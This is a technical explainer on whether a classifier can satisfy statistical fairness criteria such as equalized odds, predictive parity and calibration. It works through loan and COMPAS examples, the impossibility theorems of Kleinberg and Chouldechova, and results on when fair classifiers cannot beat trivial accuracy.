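# Whether a non-discriminatory classifier can be built for a given task

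## What it means for a classifier to be non-discriminatory

A classifier is a rule that sorts people into outcomes using information about them. Banks use classifiers to grant or refuse loans, courts use them to flag defendants who may reoffend, and doctors use them to pick out patients who probably have a disease. Most of these rules now come from machine learning, in which a program fits a rule to past cases to predict the outcomes of new ones. Such a rule can be accurate on average and still work much worse for one ethnic group or sex than for another.

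Researchers have defined a family of statistical conditions called fairness criteria. A classifier is "non-discriminatory" in this narrow, technical sense when it meets a stated criterion, though a court might well judge the same system differently. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that fairness is a social and ethical concept, and that a tool for predicting reoffending may pass a statistical test and still harm some groups more than others, depending on how and where people use it.

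Whether a classifier can meet a non-discrimination criterion depends first on the task, which consists of a population, the information available about each person, and the outcome to predict. The label, Y, is the true outcome. In lending, Y = 1 for someone who would repay a loan and Y = 0 for someone who would default. The features, X, are the available information, such as income and credit history. Many classifiers compute a score, S, from the features, often an estimate of the probability that Y = 1, and compare it with a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the decision, Ŷ, is 1 and the applicant gets the loan. A sensitive attribute, A, such as ethnicity, sex or disability, divides the population into groups. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom Y = 1.

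A person's features rarely fully determine the outcome Y. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) model this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* by assigning each combination of features a fixed fraction of people with Y = 1. If 900 of 1,000 applicants with identical records will repay, no rule based only on those records can separate the 900 from the other 100.

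### A lender with two groups of applicants

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a loan, and 800 people in group A would repay it, compared with 200 in group B. The lender uses the same classifier for everyone and lends to those it predicts will repay. In each group, the classifier is right about 80% of the people who would repay and 80% of those who would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
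|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 800 | 200 |
| Repayers approved | 640 | 160 |
| Defaulters approved | 40 | 160 |
| Total approved | 680 | 320 |
| Repayers refused | 160 | 40 |
| Defaulters refused | 160 | 640 |

Whether a classifier discriminates depends on the criterion used. Suppose a lender approves 68% of applicants in group A and 32% in group B. The lender fails a criterion that requires equal approval rates, but meets one that requires equal approval rates among creditworthy applicants, because 80% of them get a loan in either group. It fails a third criterion, equal repayment rates among approved borrowers, because 94% of them repay in group A (640 of 680) and 50% in group B (160 of 320).

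### The group criteria and the complaints behind them

The applicant's complaint is about approval rates. Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires them to be equal:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The expression on the left is the probability of approval for a member of group a. The formula does not take into account who would repay. This is a weakness, but it can also be an advantage if past injustice has shaped the labels. Chouldechova considers the criterion well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to motivate for predicting reoffending.

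Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to demographic parity. A lender could choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still satisfy it, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. The criterion also rules out perfect prediction whenever base rates differ. In the loan example, a lender with perfect foresight would approve 800 people in group A and 200 in group B. To equalize the rates, it would have to refuse repayers in A, approve defaulters in B, or do both. That would mean at least 600 wrong decisions out of 2,000, so the lender would be right at most 70% of the time, which is worse than the fallible check.

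Hardt and colleagues proposed to compare like with like instead. Equal opportunity looks only at people who truly have the favourable outcome, and requires the same acceptance rate for them in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

This quantity is the true positive rate. If it were lower in one group, a creditworthy applicant in that group who was turned down could complain that they would have had a better chance in the other group. On the lender's figures, the rate is 80% in both groups, so nobody can make that complaint.

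Equalized odds adds the same condition for people with the unfavourable outcome, so that the equation must hold for Y = 0 as well as for Y = 1:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

For y = 0, the quantity is the false positive rate, here the share of defaulters who get a loan. It is 20% in both groups (40 of 200 and 160 of 800), so the check satisfies equalized odds exactly. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues think the criterion creates a useful incentive, because a lender whose model works well only for the majority has to improve it for everyone else before it can benefit from the model's full accuracy.

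Equal error rates is the same requirement from the other side. Chouldechova, who calls it error rate balance, asks for equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = b)

The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate, so for yes-or-no decisions this is equalized odds again. It is easily confused with a much weaker condition, equal overall error rates, P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = a). Suppose the lender stops using the check, approves everyone in group A and refuses everyone in group B. It makes 200 mistakes in each group, an error rate of 20%, the same as with the check. But no creditworthy person in group B can get a loan. Overall error rates can be equal even when the lender decides by group membership alone, which is why the criteria separate false positives from false negatives.

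The accountant's point corresponds to predictive parity. Among people with a positive prediction, the same share in each group must prove positive:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

The check fails this criterion badly, by 94% to 50%. Suppose a default costs the lender five times what a repaid loan earns. The approved loans in group A then earn 440 units and those in group B lose 640, so the lender has a commercial reason to value a pass from group B less. In medicine, the concern is whether a positive result means the same thing for every patient. *FairBED* (2026), a paper on the design of experiments, notes that healthcare increasingly prioritizes this criterion.

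The best-known dispute in the field was over these last criteria. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants in American courts for their risk of reoffending. A "positive" in this case is a prediction of high risk, so a false positive harms the person who receives it. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova reanalysed the data and confirmed both findings. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool cannot in general satisfy both criteria.

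Calibration applies the accountant's test to the score itself, before anyone sets a threshold. At every score value, people in each group must have the same chance of the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b), for every s

A stronger version, which Kleinberg and colleagues use, also requires that chance to equal the score. A score of 0.7 then means a 70% chance "whoever carries it" (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Kleinberg and colleagues explain that otherwise, anybody using the scores would have a clear incentive to treat the two groups differently. For example, a score of 0.7 might go with 80% repayment in one group and 60% in the other.

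Calibration looks like predictive parity under another name, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes some confusion in the literature about how the two relate. Chouldechova holds that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity once a threshold turns it into decisions, and the loan example bears this out. Let the lender combine the check with group membership and give each applicant the repayment rate of people like them:

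- 0.94 for a pass in group A
- 0.5 for a fail in group A
- 0.5 for a pass in group B
- 0.06 for a fail in group B

The scores are calibrated (apart from rounding), because half of those who score 0.5 repay in either group, and each of the other two scores occurs in only one group. If a lender approves everyone who scores 0.5 or more, all of group A gets a loan and 80% of them repay, compared with 50% of those approved in group B.

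### Individual fairness, and what counts cannot reveal

All these criteria compare averages. A person can suffer an arbitrary decision inside a group whose averages are in perfect order, and Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, give examples in which demographic parity holds while the result is blatantly unfair to individuals. Their alternative, individual fairness, is the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. It needs a metric d(x, y), a number that expresses how different two people are for the purpose at hand, and a classifier M that gives each person a probability of each outcome. The condition is:

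D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

D measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no loan decision with the simplest choice of D, the chances of approval for two applicants at distance 0.1 may differ by at most ten percentage points. Ordinary thresholds break this rule near the cut-off, where a trivial difference in score separates certain approval from certain refusal. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the classifier randomize.

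Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying access to the metric is among the most challenging aspects of their framework, and suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, still finds that the difficulty of defining suitable metrics hinders the idea in practice. Group criteria require only groups, decisions and (except for demographic parity) outcomes, which are less contentious than a metric. This largely explains why group criteria dominate the research on what developers can build.

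Hardt and colleagues call a criterion "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint statistics of label, attribute and prediction. They illustrate the limits of such criteria with two imagined worlds. In one, the most accurate score uses something that merely marks the group, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. In the other, it uses wealth, which directly determines repayment and happens to differ between the groups. Most people would call the first profiling but would hesitate to say the same of the second. Hardt and colleagues choose the numbers so that both worlds produce identical statistics, which means the two scores either both meet an oblivious criterion or both fail it. Meeting such a criterion therefore establishes something definite about rates, but not how the disparity, or its absence, came about.

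### Fair and useful at once

If a lender cared only about fairness, it could use a trivial classifier, which gives everyone the same decision. Approving all 2,000 applicants makes the approval rate, true positive rate and false positive rate 100% in both groups, which satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. Refusing everyone also satisfies all three. So does a lottery with the same odds for each applicant, which satisfies individual fairness as well, whatever the similarity metric. Approving everyone violates predictive parity, however, because 80% of borrowers in group A repay and only 20% in group B do.

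A rule that meets the criterion may still not be useful. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a useful rule should at least be more accurate than the best trivial classifier, which always predicts the more common outcome. The accuracy of this baseline is the larger of P(Y = 0) and P(Y = 1). Half of the 2,000 applicants would repay, so the baseline here is 50%. The check is 80% accurate and satisfies equalized odds, so a rule for this task can be both useful and fair in that sense. The paper also proves that on some tasks no rule satisfying equal opportunity is more accurate than the baseline.

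Accuracy is a crude measure of a classifier's usefulness because it treats approving a bad loan and rejecting a good one as equal mistakes. Hardt and colleagues assign each kind of mistake its own loss and look for the fair rule with the lowest expected loss. The question has the same structure under both measures.

How strictly one reads "equal" also matters. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, observe that exact parity generally conflicts with accuracy and that nobody can guarantee it on finite data. Practitioners therefore set a tolerance on either the difference between two rates or their ratio. For approval rates, *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) gives both forms, a difference of at most some small ε or a ratio of at least 0.8. The second is the "80%" or "four-fifths" rule from American employment law. The lender fails it, with a ratio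 of 0.47 (32% over 68%).

Measuring the gap between groups as a difference or as a ratio can lead to different conclusions. Approval rates of 2% and 1% differ by only one percentage point, but their ratio is 0.5, which fails the four-fifths rule. Rates of 90% and 75% pass the rule despite a gap of 15 percentage points. A claim that a method "achieves fairness" therefore means little unless the claimant specifies the measure and tolerance.

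A measured gap is also only an estimate. Ferrara warns that auditors who compare a single figure with a fixed threshold will raise false alarms over small groups. The loan check's true gap on equal opportunity is zero, but an auditor who drew 50 repayers at random from each group would see a gap of ten points or more in roughly one audit in four.

### Three uses of a sensitive attribute

A lender can discover that its classifier approves 68% of one group and 32% of the other only if it knows who belongs to which group. *Blind Justice* (2018), a paper on keeping such data encrypted, describes the resulting conflict. A decision-maker should leave ethnicity or sex out of consideration to avoid treating people differently because of it, but somebody has to examine the same attribute to avoid decisions that affect the groups unequally. The conflict eases when we distinguish using the attribute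 to make decisions from using it to check them.

A sensitive attribute can be used to measure a disparity. This requires the attribute for a set of past cases, perhaps only a sample, and the person deciding on loans need never see it. The attribute can also be used in training to fit a model with a smaller disparity, and the finished model may not need it. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) describes a decision tree whose training method adjusts the penalty for each prediction according to the person's group. The tree then makes its predictions from the other features alone. The paper also notes that, as a result, developers may have the attribute during training but lack it after deployment, when they want to check the live system.

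The last use of the attribute is in deciding a case, where an applicant's group can affect their result. Hardt and colleagues' correction takes an existing score and, where necessary, sets a different threshold for each group, so it needs the attribute both to work out the thresholds and to apply them to each new applicant. Song and colleagues call a setting "attribute-aware" if the attribute is available both in training and at prediction, and "attribute-blind" if it is available only in training. Even an attribute-blind method, in this sense, requires a training set that records everyone's group.

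The loan check does not use the attribute to make decisions, and its error rates need no correction because they are equal across groups. The lender would still need to know its applicants' groups to find out whether the rates are equal.

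## Why fairness criteria conflict when base rates differ

The dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe over COMPAS depended on a few rates. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) covers people COMPAS scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The reporters counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and treated any score above "low" (5 or more out of 10) as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

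| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, of those predicted to | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the false positive and false negative rates, while Northpointe relied on the bottom row, where the groups differ by only four points. Flores and colleagues (2016) sided with Northpointe, concluding in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias in COMPAS itself. A stricter cut-off does not resolve the dispute, because black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives when ProPublica counted only "high" scores as positive.

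In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that a processing error in ProPublica's data raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorts the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's central finding still holds.

### The identity behind the dispute

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' figures constrain each other. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. Every yes-or-no classifier sorts the group into four cells, which together make up its confusion matrix:

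| | Predicted positive | Predicted negative |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | N × p × TPR | N × p × (1 − TPR) |
| Truly negative | N × (1 − p) × FPR | N × (1 − p) × (1 − FPR) |

The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of the left-hand column that is truly positive. False positives therefore stand to true positives as 1 − PPV stands to PPV:

[(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × TPR] = (1 − PPV) / PPV

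Solving for the false positive rate gives the identity:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

The first factor is the base rate expressed as odds. In the loan example, the odds of repayment are 4 in group A (800 to 200) and 1/4 in group B. The ratio of approved defaulters to approved repayers is 1/16 in group A (40 to 640) and 1 in group B. The true positive rate is 0.8 in both groups. The identity therefore gives a false positive rate of 4 × 1/16 × 0.8 = 0.2 for group A and 1/4 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.2 for group B, which matches the table of loan decisions.

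If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, their false positive rates must differ by the same factor as their odds, which is 16 for the lender. To raise the repayment rate among group B's borrowers from 50% to group A's 94% while still approving 80% of repayers, the lender would have to approve only 10 of group B's defaulters instead of 160. The false positive rate would then be 1.25% in group B and 20% in group A.

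The same arithmetic shows how much of the COMPAS gap in false positive rates the base rates account for. The odds of reoffending were 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, a ratio of 1.63. If predictive values and true positive rates had been equal, the false positive rate for black defendants would still have been 1.63 times as high. The actual ratio was 1.91. COMPAS also correctly flagged a larger share of black reoffenders (72% against 52%), which widened the gap, while its slightly higher predictive value for black defendants narrowed it. The difference in base rates therefore explains much of the disparity but does not make a disparity of this size inevitable. In *The impossibility of "fairness"*, Miconi (2017) warns against using such results as a cover for obvious injustices.

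Miconi adds another measure to the conflict, the number of positive predictions divided by the number of actual positives. COMPAS predicted that 58.8% of black defendants would reoffend, and 51.4% did. For white defendants it predicted 34.8%, and 39.3% did. On this measure the tool was harsher on black defendants. Miconi proves that when base rates differ, a classifier that makes both kinds of error can equalize only one of the following:

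- true and false positive rates
- the predictive values of positive and negative predictions
- the ratio of predicted to actual positives

A classifier can still satisfy parts of different criteria at once. The lender who approves only 10 defaulters in group B has equal predictive values for approvals, equal true positive rates and an equal ratio of approvals to repayers (0.85) in both groups, but the false positive rates are then very unequal.

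Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ. A group's approval rate is FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), where p is the share of the group that would repay. If TPR and FPR are equal across groups but p is not, the approval rates can match only when TPR = FPR, which means repayers are no more likely than defaulters to get a loan.

The identity allows an exception when a classifier makes no false positives. PPV is then 100% in every group, and the true positive rates can also be equal, even if the classifier misses many people. For example, a lender could approve half the repayers in each group, choosing only applicants who are certain to repay, but few real tasks have features that identify anyone with certainty.

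### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for scores. They assume that the score's designer already knows what fraction of people with each combination of features is positive. The score may use any rule based on those features, including a random one, and the features may reveal a person's group. Because the designer already has all the information the features provide about who is positive, a larger dataset or better learning method would not remove the conflict, and the result applies to human judges as well as software.

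The theorem concerns three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** This is the stronger form of calibration, in which each score equals the actual chance of the outcome in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People who are truly positive have the same average score in each group.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People who are truly negative have the same average score in each group.

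The balance conditions extend equalized odds from decisions to scores. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the features allow perfect prediction.

The proof takes a few lines. Under calibration, 100 people with a score of 0.7 include 70 positives, and their scores add up to 70. Over a whole group, then, the scores add up to the number of positives, and the average score equals the base rate p. Let x be the average score of negatives and y that of positives. Then

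(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, so does the factor p / (1 − p), and both equations can hold only when y = 1 and x = 0. Every positive then has a score of 1 and every negative a score of 0, which is perfect prediction. Calibrated scores also can't have the same average in both groups (the scoring version of demographic parity), because each group's average equals its base rate.

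With the lender's calibrated scores from the previous section (0.94 and 0.5 in group A, 0.5 and 0.06 in group B), people who would repay have an average score of 0.85 in group A and 0.41 in group B.

Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions, but do not guarantee it. The simplest way to meet them is to assign everyone the shared base rate as their score, but the lender then learns nothing about individuals. A more informative score may still violate at least one condition.

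### How accuracy narrows the conflict

The conflict shrinks as predictions of loan repayment improve, though nobody predicts repayment perfectly. The table below shows the conflict at different levels of accuracy for the lender's check. At each level, the check is equally accurate for repayers and defaulters in both groups.

| Accuracy of the check | Repaid, of those approved in A | Repaid, of those approved in B | Gap in points |
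|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94.1% | 50.0% | 44.1 |
| 90% | 97.3% | 69.2% | 28.1 |
| 95% | 98.7% | 82.6% | 16.1 |
| 99% | 99.7% | 96.1% | 3.6 |

Equalized odds holds exactly in every row, so the only remaining conflict is the gap in predictive value. The gap shrinks as the check becomes more accurate, which is why Miconi recommends improving the predictor, but even at 95% accuracy it is still too large for most purposes. How much a developer can improve the predictor depends on how well the features predict the outcome.

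### What a small tolerance buys

The theorems concern exact equality, which practitioners rarely demand. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The closer the score comes to meeting the conditions, the closer the task must be to one of those two cases. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) argues that, in practice, models that nearly satisfy several criteria are abundant.

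Their first calculation uses overall accuracy instead of predictive value. They allow the groups to differ by at most γ in false positive rate, false negative rate and accuracy, and work out what share of all possible pairs of error rates remains feasible. If the base rates differ by d, the share is

4γ/d − 4γ²/d²

With a tolerance of five points, 75% of the pairs are feasible when base rates differ by 20 points, and 31% are feasible when they differ by 60 points, as in the loan example. These figures understate the difficulty, because equal accuracy conflicts with equal error rates far less than equal predictive value does. For example, the lender's original check has exactly equal accuracy and error rates in both groups.

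When Bell and colleagues included predictive value again, they could not find a simple formula. They used a solver to count the feasible combinations of rates on a grid with steps of one percentage point, excluding perfect predictors.

| Largest difference allowed | Solutions for base rates of 40% and 50% | Solutions for base rates of 20% and 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 0 |
| 2 points | 106 | 0 |
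| 5 points | 1,116 | 3 |
| 10 points | 8,264 | 142 |

The counts depend on the grid, so only comparisons between them are informative. Base rates of 40% and 50%, close to those in the COMPAS data, leave plenty of room at five points, while the loan example's base rates leave hardly any.

A tolerance in percentage points can also hide a large relative difference. A better check might approve 80% of repayers in both groups, 5% of defaulters in group A and 1% of defaulters in group B. Its predictive values would be 98.5% and 95.2%, so the groups differ by less than five points on every measure. But a defaulter in group A would be five times as likely to get a loan as one in group B.

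Bell and colleagues recognize this problem and use ratios in their experiments on real data. They took 16 prediction tasks from five datasets: Ukrainian school exams, Portuguese students' results, Taiwanese loans, a Bangladeshi diabetes questionnaire and an American population survey. For each task they looked for a list of k people to select, such as the students who would get extra tutoring. To imitate an imperfect model, they required that 30% of the people on each list be selected wrongly. They also required the ratios between groups in false positive rate, false negative rate and predictive value to all lie between 0.8 and 1.2.

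Of 32 combinations of task and sensitive attribute, 29 had at least one list length that worked. The three failures were a Ukrainian-language exam by sex, a German exam by urban or rural residence, and loan default by education. Base rates for the Ukrainian-language exam were only 6.4 points apart (4.3% and 10.7%). A travel-time task allowed lists of up to 55% of the sample, even though its base rates differed by up to 20.6 points across racial groups.

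The identity helps explain this, because it depends on the ratio between the groups' odds. The highest odds were at least 2.7 times the lowest in the three failures, and about 2.4 times or less in all but one of the successes. A difference of a few percentage points between base rates changes this ratio much more when the outcome is rare.

The exception is diabetes by sex, where 90% of the women and 45% of the men had the disease and the odds differed by a factor of 11. Lists of 5% to 10% of patients still passed. The test is weak here because a short list misses most true cases in every group, so the false negative rates are all close to 100% and their ratio is close to 1. If a list includes 5% of one group's true cases and 15% of the other's, the miss rates are 95% and 85%, which passes with a ratio of 0.89. A diabetes list that kept strictly to the limits would have to include men with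 the disease at more than three times the rate of women with it, so it would badly fail equal opportunity measured as a ratio of true positive rates.

The solver also used the true outcomes to choose each list, so the experiments show that near-fair selections exist, but Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a model that makes them from the features alone. Their rule of thumb is that a five-point tolerance is often enough when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and sometimes when they differ by up to 20. Dividing people by several attributes at once tends to increase the differences in base rates. For income in the American data, the largest difference was 19.6 points by race and 29.6 by race and sex together, and the longest workable list fell from 50% of the sample to 35%.

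### Whether every criterion is a requirement of fairness

The theorems create a moral dilemma only if fairness requires all the conflicting criteria. Several philosophers and legal scholars deny that it does.

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that equal false positive rates have no direct bearing on fairness. In Long's view, a fair procedure sets a risk threshold that gives proper weight to the interests of everyone who might be wrongly judged. Equalizing false positive rates between groups with different base rates usually means applying different thresholds to equally risky people.

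The loan check does this. It refuses 320 applicants in group A who failed it and approves 320 in group B who passed it, although half of each set would repay. A refused applicant from group A could reasonably ask why applicants from group B with the same chance of repayment were approved. Long adds a variation on COMPAS in which a high score brings a cash payment instead of detention. Equal false positive rates would then require black defendants to have a higher score than white defendants to get the money.

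In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) goes further with a thought experiment about coins. Each person gets a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and goes to a random room. The algorithm uses the label as its score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Room A has twelve coins labelled 0.75 and eight labelled 0.125. Room B has ten labelled 0.6 and ten labelled 0.4. In each room, 10 of the 20 coins land heads, so the base rates are equal.

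| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Landed heads, of those predicted to | 75% | 60% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |

The algorithm ignores which room a person is in, and no better algorithm is possible. Yet it violates demographic parity, equalized odds, predictive parity and every other criterion that Hedden considers except calibration within groups. It violates them because room B has more borderline coins, which are harder to predict. Since a perfectly fair algorithm can violate all of these criteria, Hedden concludes that fairness doesn't require any of them.

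Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that equal predictive value concerns how much a judge should believe a score, whereas fairness mostly concerns how the judge should act. Hellman instead compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. With COMPAS, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for black defendants and about half the false negative rate for white defendants. Hellman treats such a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, perhaps because of biased data or an earlier injustice, but not as unfair in itself.

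The best answer to Hedden is that people differ from coins in ways that matter morally. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarizes a paper arguing that different types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. The label on a coin gives that coin's own chance of landing heads. A credit score usually reflects how other people with similar records behaved, and a careful borrower may have little in common with them beyond the record. A second difference, which Hedden acknowledges, is that race and gender, unlike room membership, are bases of historical oppression and influence the features used in a prediction.

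Calibration alone can also miss serious mistreatment. Suppose the lender stops checking records in group B and gives everyone there a score of 0.2, the group's base rate. The scores are still calibrated. But if the lender approves everyone with a score of at least 0.5, all of group A gets a loan and nobody in group B does, including its 200 repayers. Comparing true positive rates reveals the problem. Hedden can accept this example, because he claims only that calibration may be necessary for fairness, not that it is sufficient, and he allows that violations of other criteria may be evidence of bias. The coin case shows that unequal error rates are not always unfair, but it gives no reason to stop measuring them, especially where a developer has chosen which features to collect and for whom.

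The impossibility theorems do not rule out a useful classifier that meets a single fairness criterion. The loan check, for example, satisfies equalized odds and is still useful. On some tasks, however, requiring equal opportunity alone removes all the accuracy that a classifier could add.

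## Tasks on which a fair classifier cannot be accurate

Suppose the lender no longer has the check and knows only each applicant's group. The most accurate rule then approves everyone in A, where 80% would repay, and refuses everyone in B, where 20% would. It classifies 1,600 of the 2,000 applicants correctly, or 80%, but violates equal opportunity as much as any rule could.

The lender has little room to repair this. Applicants within a group look identical, so the lender can only approve some share of them at random. If that share is α in group A and β in group B, then α and β are also the true positive rates, and

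accuracy = 0.5 + 0.3 × (α − β)

Equal opportunity requires α = β. Accuracy is then 50% whatever the common rate, the same as a trivial classifier's. Allowing a gap of five points between α and β raises the achievable accuracy only to 51.5%.

Restoring the check raises the highest accuracy a lender can reach under equalized odds from 50% to 80%. It does not raise the highest accuracy for a lender who ignores fairness. Applicants who fail the check in group A or pass it in group B repay exactly half the time, so even a lender who uses both the check and group membership gets at most 1,600 decisions right.

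### When the features leave the outcome uncertain

Pinzón and colleagues attribute the problem to uncertainty about the label. They call a task deterministic if q, the probability that a person with given features and group membership has Y = 1, is always 0 or 1, and probabilistic otherwise. On a deterministic task, the Bayes-optimal classifier (the most accurate rule given the available information) makes no mistakes, so requiring equal opportunity does not reduce accuracy.

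On a probabilistic task, the Bayes-optimal classifier approves everyone whose chance of repaying, q, is above one half, which may include most of one group's repayers and few of the other's. Randomizing does not remove the difficulty. If a lender without the check approves each applicant with probability equal to their chance of repaying, it approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B, a gap of 60 percentage points, with an accuracy of 68%.

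The main theorem is that for any set of features with at least two possible values, there is a distribution of features, groups and outcomes on which no rule satisfying equal opportunity is more accurate than the best trivial classifier. This is true even for rules that use the group or randomize, and even when the designer knows q exactly, so more data would not help. Cummings and colleagues had proved a similar result in 2019, but only for classifiers that also satisfy differential privacy, a formal limit on what a trained model can reveal about any one person.

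The proof constructs a task with three kinds of people. In lending terms, group C has weak applicants, who repay with a chance q₁ below one half, and strong applicants, whose chance is above one half. Everyone in group D has the same chance q₃, also above one half. The best trivial rule is to approve everyone. To beat it, the lender has to refuse some weak applicants in C, and each refusal gains 1 − 2q₁ correct decisions on average. But some of those people would have repaid, so equal opportunity obliges the lender to turn away the same share of repayers in D, where each refusal costs 2q₃ − 1 correct decisions. The exchange always loses if two conditions hold:

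- q₁ + q₃ is at least 1, so a refusal in D costs at least as much as a refusal in C gains.
- The number of repayers in C, divided by q₁, is smaller than the number of people in D, so the lender must refuse more people in D than in C.

Pinzón and colleagues make the argument geometrically. Accuracy and true positive rates are linear in the numbers of people approved, so the possible rules fill a box and the fair ones lie on a plane through it. The conditions ensure that accuracy on the plane is highest at the corner where everyone is approved.

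They also give a small example outside this construction. Scaled to 800 loan applicants, it looks like this:

| | Applicants | Would repay | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group C, weak record | 300 | 135 | 45% |
| Group C, strong record | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| Group D, weak record | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| Group D, strong record | 200 | 160 | 80% |

Approving everyone is correct for 520 applicants, or 65%. Refusing the 300 applicants in group C with weak records raises this to 550 (69%), but then only 75 of that group's 210 repayers get a loan. If the lender refuses just 100 of the 300, it turns away 55 defaulters and 45 repayers, a gain of 10 correct decisions. Those 45 are 21% of group C's repayers, so to treat repayers in both groups equally, the lender must also refuse 21% of group D's, about 66 people. Even if it refuses only group D applicants with weak records, it must turn away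 about 89 of them, of whom only 22 are defaulters, and it loses 44 correct decisions. Allowing a five-point gap between the groups' approval rates for repayers would raise the best accuracy from 65% to 65.3%.

The fairness frontier is the highest accuracy that any classifier can reach at each permitted level of disparity, and researchers can estimate it from data. Pinzón and colleagues prove that when there are finitely many kinds of people, the achievable pairs of error and opportunity gap form a convex polygon. The frontier is part of the polygon's edge, so each equal increase in the permitted gap raises the highest achievable accuracy by no more than the previous increase did.

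### Which tasks escape

Pinzón and colleagues also show that a fair and useful rule exists whenever each group contains some people who are more likely than not to have the outcome and some who are less likely than not. If refusing everyone is the best trivial rule, the lender can start there and approve a small share of the likely repayers in each group, choosing the shares so that the true positive rates match. Each approval raises expected accuracy. If approving everyone is the best trivial rule, the lender can refuse small shares of the likely defaulters instead. The shares may have to be tiny, and the gain in accuracy may be tiny too.

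A task can fail this condition and still be fine. With the check, nobody in group A has a chance of repaying below one half and nobody in group B has one above it, yet the lender reaches 80% accuracy fairly. *On the Incompatibility of Accuracy and Equal Opportunity* (2024), a later version of the paper, characterizes the compatible tasks. When there are finitely many kinds of applicant, the exchange argument also gives a test simple enough to do by hand. Let R be the number of repayers in a group and q the lowest chance of repaying among its members. If approving everyone is the best trivial rule, a fair rule can beat it exactly when

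R_a / q_a + R_b / q_b > 2 × (R_a + R_b)

To see why, suppose the lender turns away a share r of the repayers in both groups, starting with the least promising applicants. The total number of refusals is then r times the left-hand side, and r × (R_a + R_b) of them are mistakes, because those applicants would have repaid. The lender gains only if fewer than half of the refusals are mistakes.

| Task | Left-hand side | Right-hand side | Fair and useful rule? |
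|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, group membership only | 2,000 | 2,000 | No |
| Loans, with the check | 5,000 | 2,000 | Yes |
| The 800 applicants | 880 | 1,040 | No |

Even when two groups have equal base rates, a fair classifier may be unable to make useful predictions. Suppose that 70% of people would repay a loan in each of two groups of 1,000. In the first group, the records identify 250 people with a 40% chance of repaying and 750 with an 80% chance. In the second, the records reveal nothing, so everyone has a 70% chance. Refusing the 250 gains 50 correct decisions compared with accepting everyone. But equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so the classifier must also refuse about 143 people at random in the second group, which loses about 57 correct decisions. Equal base rates remove the conflict between calibration and equalized odds, but here equal opportunity alone prevents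 any gain in accuracy over accepting everyone, because the features are informative about only one group.

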